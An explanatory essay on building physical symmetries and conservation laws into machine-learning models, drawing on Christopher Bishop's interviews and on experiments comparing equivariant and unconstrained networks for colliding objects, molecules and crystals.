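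A molecule can have many orientations. Each combines the direction in which a chosen axis points with how far the molecule is turned about that axis. A sphere covers about 41,253 square degrees, so patches of 10 by 10 degrees give roughly 413 directions. Each direction allows 36 turns of 10 degrees, which makes about 15,000 orientations, and steps of 5 degrees would make eight times as many. A network doesn't need an example of every one, because energies and forces change smoothly and it can interpolate between neighbouring orientations.

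A researcher can calculate the energy once, then rotate the coordinates and reuse the answer, instead of running 15,000 simulations. This augmentation uses training time and some of the network's capacity, but no new scientific data. Scarce data are therefore a good reason to use rotational symmetry in some form, but a weaker reason to build it into the architecture. Bishop described augmentation to Machine Learning Street Talk as a way of introducing symmetries.

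### The fifth paradigm

Physics can also enter a model through its training data. Jim Gray, a computer scientist at Microsoft, divided the history of science into four paradigms: experiment, theory, computer simulation and the analysis of very large data sets. Bishop adds a fifth, in which researchers run a simulator many times and train a neural network on the results. He calls the trained network an emulator and told Strickland in December 2024 that it is usually 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than the simulator.

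He was still making this case in March 2025, when Ian Krietzberg interviewed him for the podcast *The Deep View: Conversations*. He said that almost the first thing one tries gives a thousandfold speed-up at the same accuracy, and that hard work may raise it to 10,000-fold. But someone who needs only one answer is better off running the simulator, because generating the data and training the emulator is worthwhile only if the emulator will be used many times.

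Suppose a simulation takes one hour, and an emulator needs 10,000 simulations as training data plus 1,000 hours of training, after which it runs 1,000 times faster than the simulator. The emulator breaks even after about 11,000 uses. For a million molecules, the simulator would take a million hours and the emulator 12,000, including the time to create the training data and train it. Overall, the emulator is about 83 times faster, well short of 1,000 but still enough to make an impractical search feasible.

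Bishop's earliest example comes from his last project in the fusion programme. A tokamak uses a ring-shaped magnetic field to hold a plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas whose shape the operators have to control from moment to moment. Solving the Grad–Shafranov equation gives the shape from magnetic measurements around the plasma, but Bishop's computers were about a million times too slow to do this in real time. His team left a workstation solving the equation for days and weeks, and stored the solutions with the matching measurements. They then trained a two-layer network with a few thousand parameters to predict the shape directly from the measurements. To run it fast enough, they built special hardware that kept the signals analogue and held the weights in digitally set resistors. According to Bishop, this was the first time a neural network had controlled a tokamak plasma in real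 time.

By his account, the network was ordinary, and its physics came from the solved equations it trained on. So in his founding example of the fifth paradigm, physical knowledge was essential but did not have to be in the architecture.

### Whether simulated data remove the scarcity

When a simulator can produce training data on demand, data need not be scarce for a narrow problem that people solve repeatedly. The tokamak team could keep generating solutions until they had enough. Weather forecasters are even better off because, as Bishop told Krietzberg, weather centres run their simulations every few hours anyway and have a huge archive.

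Accurate data about molecules are harder to get. Bishop explained in the keynote that the computation needed to solve Schrödinger's equation exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons. If each extra electron doubled the computation, a computer twice as fast could handle only one more electron, so faster computers would help much less than they did in chess. Researchers use approximate methods instead, but the accurate ones still require a lot of computation. In *Supercomputer Emulator*, a 2022 interview with IEEE Spectrum, Bishop said that emulators are typically no more accurate than the data used to train them, so an emulator trained on plentiful but rough simulations will usually give rough answers too.

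Simulated training data also cover very few of the possible molecules. Bishop told Strickland that about 10⁶⁰ small organic molecules might serve as drugs, so a billion simulations would sample one in 10⁵¹. In the terms he used in 2013, such a data set is computationally large but statistically small. He had warned IEEE Spectrum that emulators may do badly on cases very different from their training data. A rotational symmetry holds for all 10⁶⁰ molecules, including those unlike any in the training set, but it doesn't help with chemistry the model has never seen.

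Another way to deal with scarce data is to train a model first on a related problem that has more. Air pollution is measured by far fewer sensors than the weather, so Bishop's group first trained a large model on varied atmospheric data and then adjusted it with the small amount of pollution data available. He told Krietzberg that the result was much more accurate than a model trained on the pollution data alone could be. Bishop and Bishop count this kind of transfer as an inductive bias, because it assumes that the two tasks are similar. But most of the useful structure comes from data rather than from equations built into the network, which is closer to what Sutton recommends. Scarce data is therefore a weaker argument for Bishop's built-in physics than the exactness of physical laws.

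### Whether built-in physics could block new physics

Llorens raised the objection that physics is still changing, so a model with current physics built in might be unable to learn later discoveries. Bishop answered that his group works on drugs and materials, where the fundamental equations are well understood and laws such as energy conservation hold very accurately. He saw more room for discovery in larger systems, where scientists rely on approximate laws based partly on observation. New behaviour can emerge there without violating the conservation of energy.

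This is a good answer for someone designing a battery, but it doesn't cover research into the fundamental laws. Bishop told Machine Learning Street Talk that Newton's laws are approximations, and the interview touched on Neptune and Mercury. In the 1840s astronomers saw that Uranus was off course. They trusted Newton's law of gravity, so they inferred that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, which led them to Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also failed to fit the law, some looked for another planet, but there wasn't one. Newton's law was slightly wrong, and Einstein's general relativity explained the difference.

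Symmetries are safer to build into a model than particular equations because they leave many possible laws open. A model with Newton's inverse-square formula built in could never have fitted Mercury's orbit exactly, but one that assumed only that the Sun's pull is the same in every direction could have, because Einstein's correction for Mercury keeps that symmetry.

Even in physics, built-in assumptions can be wrong. Most physicists assumed that the laws of nature were the same in a mirror, until Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues found in the winter of 1956–57 that radioactive cobalt nuclei violate this symmetry. A network with mirror symmetry built in could not have reproduced their result, however much data it had. But its errors would have stayed large, and someone comparing its predictions with the measurements would have seen that an assumption had failed. Bishop insisted to Krietzberg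 that experiment is the ultimate arbiter of truth in science, and that principle matters most in cases like this.

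## Experiments on whether physical symmetry must be built in

Several groups have trained networks with and without built-in symmetry on the same physical problems. Building in a symmetry could reduce a network's errors for the same data, reduce them for the same computation, or make the network obey a law exactly instead of approximately. The results differ across these three possible benefits, though people often argue as if they were one.

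### Colliding objects

The cleanest comparison is *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024). They simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten solid objects fall and collide, then compared two transformers that were given the objects at two moments and had to predict where they would be at the next. One was an ordinary transformer, and the other was equivariant, meaning that its predictions rotate, shift and reflect with the scene.

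They first gave both networks practically unlimited data and varied the training computation from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. The equivariant network had about half the error at every budget, and both errors fell at similar rates as the budget grew. The ordinary transformer's error fell roughly as C^−0.268, where C is the computation, so it would need about 13 times as much computation (2^(1/0.268)) to halve its error and match the equivariant network at the original budget.

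These budgets measure theoretical operations rather than training time. The equivariant network used many small operations that left the hardware partly idle, and two networks with the same operation count could differ up to tenfold in training time. Slow code could therefore cancel most of the thirteenfold advantage.

In a second experiment, Brehmer and colleagues fixed the compute budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of distinct examples by a factor of 100,000. With few examples, the equivariant network did much better than the ordinary transformer, but the transformer matched it when they randomly transformed the scenes on each pass through the data. When there was enough data that each example appeared only once, this augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network still did better.

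In this experiment, rotated copies made up for scarce data, but built-in symmetry kept an advantage in computation. This is nearly the reverse of the usual argument that built-in symmetry matters when data are scarce and stops mattering at scale. The largest compute budget was about a millionth of what the largest language models use, so the result may not hold at that scale.

The ordinary transformer also had some physics built in. Both networks moved each object as a rigid body, which improved accuracy substantially in early tests, and both ignored the order in which the objects' surfaces were listed. The experiment therefore tested only the effect of adding one more symmetry.

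### Molecules at a fixed computing budget

Most later comparisons use interatomic potentials, which are models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them from their positions. The training data usually come from density functional theory, a widely used approximate method for solving the quantum equations.

*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) makes the strongest case for built-in symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules, in a single pass through the data. In all four, atoms exchange messages with their neighbours, but the geometric information in the messages differs between networks. The last column below is calculated from the exponents.

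| Network | Geometric information | Exponent for computation | Fall in error with ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | Relative positions, no rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Vectors that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | More detailed directional quantities that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | 60% |

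Here the gap grows with computation, and the networks ranked in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time on identical hardware. They also gave the plain network five rotated copies of every molecule, which multiplied the computation by six but did not change the exponent. In another test, they used only 1% of the molecules and repeated them 100 times. Augmentation stopped the plain network from overfitting, but eSEN's lead still grew as training continued.

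Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers shouldn't leave a network to learn symmetry on its own. But EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have rotational symmetry built in, and they differ from one another much more than EGNN differs from the plain network. Much of eSEN's advantage must come from something other than symmetry, probably its richer description of directions. The plain network was also a weak baseline. It got worse with more layers, and the researchers left out standard transformers because they had trouble training them stably at scale.

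Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, managed to train a transformer without built-in physical symmetry. They took the design of the language model LLaMA 2, removed the part that encodes word order, and gave it atom types and raw coordinates. Their model had a billion parameters, while the small version of eSEN they compared it with had six million. Both networks learned from the same four million molecules with about 10²⁰ operations. The transformer's energy error was 9% lower, but its force error was 41% higher. It also ran faster, because chips and software are well adapted to transformers.

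In the transformer's early layers, the attention between two atoms fell roughly as 1/r², where r is the distance between them, as electrostatic force does. In later layers it fell more like 1/r, as electrostatic energy does. This suggests that the transformer learned some physics, but attention scores aren't forces, and the accuracy figures are better evidence of what the network can do.

Two studies from 2026 went further with networks that learn rotations from data. Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026) trained AllScAIP, a network from Meta and Berkeley, on 102 million molecular structures (*A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*). Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained PET, a network with 730 million parameters, on large collections of crystals (*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*). The equivariant network in the table is always eSEN, but the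 version varies. Energies are in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) and distances in ångströms (Å), which are ten-billionths of a metre.

| Study and measure | Rotations learned | Rotations built in |
|---|---|---|
| Kreiman and colleagues, energy error (meV) | 118.0 | 129.8 |
| Kreiman and colleagues, force error (meV/Å) | 18.4 | 13.0 |
| Qu and colleagues, energy error per atom (meV) | 0.64 | 0.84 |
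| Qu and colleagues, force error (meV/Å) | 5.24 | 4.76 |
| Bigi and colleagues, score for finding stable crystals (higher is better) | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| Bigi and colleagues, error for crystal vibrations | 0.119 | 0.170 |

Qu and colleagues note that a software bug inflated the energy errors per atom for all the models they compared. Bigi and colleagues also tested a smaller PET on SPICE, a collection of molecules, where it had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven categories and lower force errors in five. They trained PET for three times as many passes through the data as eSEN, but estimate that the total computation was about the same because each PET pass took less.

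Networks that learn rotations now have lower energy errors and are often faster, but eSEN still predicts forces better on the large molecular data set, and simulations of moving atoms depend mainly on forces. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that unconstrained networks fall further behind as they grow.

The best-known system to drop built-in rotational symmetry is AlphaFold 3 (2024), Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. AlphaFold 2's structure module handled rotations and shifts exactly. AlphaFold 3 replaced it with a diffusion model that works on atom coordinates and learns from randomly rotated examples. Brehmer and colleagues cite it as a case where equivariant designs seemed to offer no benefit. A leading system can therefore do without the built-in symmetry, but its developers changed many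 other things at the same time, so we can't tell from AlphaFold 3 how much the symmetry had contributed.

### Molecules with a fixed amount of data

Bishop's case for built-in physics rests partly on data being scarce. To see how the benefit changes with more data, Qu and colleagues added and removed features that describe the angles and distances between atoms, a milder form of built-in knowledge than equivariance. With four million training structures, removing the features from a network of 85 million parameters raised its force error by 10%. With 102 million structures, removing them raised the force error by less than 3% and slightly lowered the energy error. The network without the features also ran about 3.6 times as fast.

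The force error of a smaller network, with 35 million parameters, still rose by 9% without the features, even after training on 102 million structures. A network apparently needs enough capacity as well as enough data to learn the geometry without them.

The advantage with little data isn't guaranteed either. In *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (November 2026) compared three designs on 10,000 to 1.16 million crystal structures. MACE, an equivariant network, usually beat M3GNet, which uses only invariant quantities. But MACE did worse when they chose 10,000 structures to cover different combinations of elements, or different chemical formulas, as evenly as possible.

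Keane and colleagues tried ten ways of choosing the training structures, and none consistently beat picking them at random when the test structures came from the same collection as the training structures. The methods that did badly tended to choose structures whose mix of elements differed most from the test set's. A chemist with money for 10,000 calculations might therefore gain as much from choosing the right compounds as from choosing an equivariant network.

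### Which symmetries a network can learn

Rotational symmetry is fairly easy to learn from examples. Bigi and colleagues estimate how many transformed copies of a structure a network would need to learn each symmetry. For rotations they get about 20,000, assuming that the energy can change noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 Å and that each atom is affected only by others within about 4 Å. That is a lot, but large data sets already contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations.

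Reordering is much harder. Swapping the labels of two identical atoms changes nothing physically, but 30 neighbours can be listed in about 3 × 10³² (30!) orders. Shifts are harder still, because a molecule could be anywhere in space. Nearly all modern potentials therefore build in both symmetries, including those their developers call unconstrained. Kreiman and colleagues' transformer is a partial exception because it receives raw coordinates, but it too ignores the order of the atoms.

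Michael Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, in which physicists represent space and time as a grid and calculate how quantum fields behave on it. Cranmer says that ordinary deep learning almost completely fails on some of these problems but works when one enforces the symmetries. He suggests that learning the symmetries from examples may take exponentially more data and computation, though he puts a question mark after "exponentially" and gives no measurements.

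A rough count supports him. The theory of the strong nuclear force has a gauge symmetry, so one can transform the fields differently at every point of the grid without changing the physics. If ten settings per point were enough to sample the possibilities, a tiny grid with four points along each of its four dimensions would have 256 points and 10²⁵⁶ combinations. By contrast, a molecule in a vacuum turns as a whole, so 20,000 rotated copies may be enough. Success with molecules therefore gives little evidence about whether a network could learn gauge symmetry.

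### When approximately right isn't enough

A network can learn rotational symmetry almost exactly. Qu and colleagues rotated 1,000 molecules and checked whether the predicted forces turned with them. Before training, the average cosine of the angle between the expected and predicted forces was 0.68. After training it was 0.9999, which corresponds to an angle of less than one degree.

An error that small is harmless for most purposes, but Bigi and colleagues found a case where it changes the result. At high temperatures, titanium forms a crystal with atoms at the corners and centre of a cube. At low temperatures this arrangement is unstable, but it is so symmetrical that the forces on every atom cancel. With an equivariant network, the crystal therefore keeps this structure. PET predicted slightly different stresses in different directions, and the crystal deformed into another structure when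 the researchers let it settle.

They repeated the exercise with 256,963 crystals. When PET derived its forces from the energy, 70% of the crystals kept their original symmetry to within 0.01 Å and 88% did to within 0.1 Å, so most of the distortions were tiny. Users can reduce them by averaging predictions over several rotations, or prevent them by removing the forces that break the crystal's symmetry. Titanium's deformation wasn't entirely a mistake, since the new structure was more stable, but someone who wanted to study the original crystal would have lost it.

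Energy conservation is more important to build in. If a network calculates forces as the slope of a single energy function, moving the atoms around any closed path takes no net energy. A network that predicts forces directly runs two or three times as fast, but its forces may add a little energy on every loop, and over a long simulation the molecule can heat up for no physical reason. When PET predicted forces directly, only 16% of the 256,963 crystals kept their symmetry to within 0.01 Å.

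The three groups whose networks learned rotations all computed forces from the energy's slope when they needed energy to be conserved. Kreiman and colleagues found that energy drifted when their transformer predicted forces directly, and that further training with forces from the slope corrected this. Qu and colleagues offer versions of their model with either kind of force. Bigi and colleagues recommend direct forces mainly for the first stage of training, or in combination with forces from the slope. The review *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) also favors energy-based models when physical consistency matters most.

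This is good evidence for a narrower version of Bishop's argument. Energy conservation was his main example of an exact law, and even researchers who let their networks learn rotational symmetry usually build in energy conservation for simulations. It is also easy to build in, because one only has to calculate the slope of the predicted energy, and the network that predicts it can still be an ordinary transformer.

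### What Bishop's own group built

Microsoft's AI for Science models combine built-in and learned physics in different proportions.

| System | Mainly built in | Mainly learned |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis molecule generator | How the protein pocket behaves under rotation | Which strings describe plausible drugs, and which might bind |
| Aurora | A grid of the atmosphere in which nearby regions interact | How the weather changes |
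| MatterGen | Rotational symmetry and the repeating pattern of a crystal | Which arrangements of atoms are likely to be stable |
| Skala | The other terms of density functional theory | The term for exchange and correlation between electrons |

Bishop described the tuberculosis project in most detail to Strickland. The aim was to find a small molecule that binds to ClpP, a protein the bacterium needs. The main part of the generator is a transformer that works on molecules written in SMILES, a standard notation that represents each molecule as a string of characters. It learns from a large database of drug-like molecules to predict the next character, as a language model predicts the next word. A string contains no coordinates, so this part doesn't have to handle rotations.

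A second part encodes the positions of the atoms in the protein's binding pocket, and Bishop said it satisfies equivariance. The transformer uses this encoding through cross-attention, which lets one network draw on information from another. A third part, a variational autoencoder, takes in a molecule already known to bind, so that the transformer can generate improved versions. The Global Health Drug Discovery Institute made the best candidate and found that it bound more than 100 times as strongly as the starting molecule.

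That laboratory result is impressive, but it doesn't show that equivariance was necessary. Bishop didn't mention a version without it, and the starting molecule or the large training database may have mattered more. The design fits his general argument because it uses exact geometry for the pocket and learns the less regular rules of drug chemistry from data.

Aurora, the atmospheric model that the group adapted to air pollution, fits it less well. Its design doesn't impose the equations of fluid flow that conventional forecasts solve. Bishop told Strickland that the varied training data were meant to push it towards modelling the underlying physics instead of copying one simulator. Weather data are plentiful, so by his own reasoning the case for building physics in is weakest here.

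MatterGen, a diffusion model that proposes new crystals, is closer to the approach Bishop recommends. It is designed so that when a crystal is rotated, the model's corrections to the atoms' positions rotate with it.

Skala (2025) falls somewhere in between. Density functional theory calculates a molecule's energy from its electron density. Most of the formula is known, but physicists and chemists have approximated the exchange-correlation term by hand for decades. Skala learns this term, including features that people used to design, from highly accurate calculations. Bishop's group thus kept the exact framework but replaced expert approximations with learning, much as Sutton would advise.

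### Cranmer's false dichotomy

In *The Bittersweet Lesson* (2025), Cranmer treats the choice between built-in knowledge and scale as a false one. Even Sutton's chess example supports this view. Nielsen points out that when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, it examined about 200 million positions a second but evaluated them with roughly 8,000 features, many drawn from expert knowledge of chess. He also quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thinks the bitter lesson applies mostly where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically, a view close to Bishop's distinction between physics and language.

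Breso-Pla, Greif and colleagues compared L-GATr, which has the relevant symmetries built in, with OmniLearn, which learns the structure of the data through large-scale pretraining. They tested both models on three particle physics tasks, including correcting simulated data and searching for unexpected events. The models performed comparably on all three, given the statistical precision of the data sets. For these problems, pretraining on a large amount of related data could give physicists much the same benefit as building in the symmetry.
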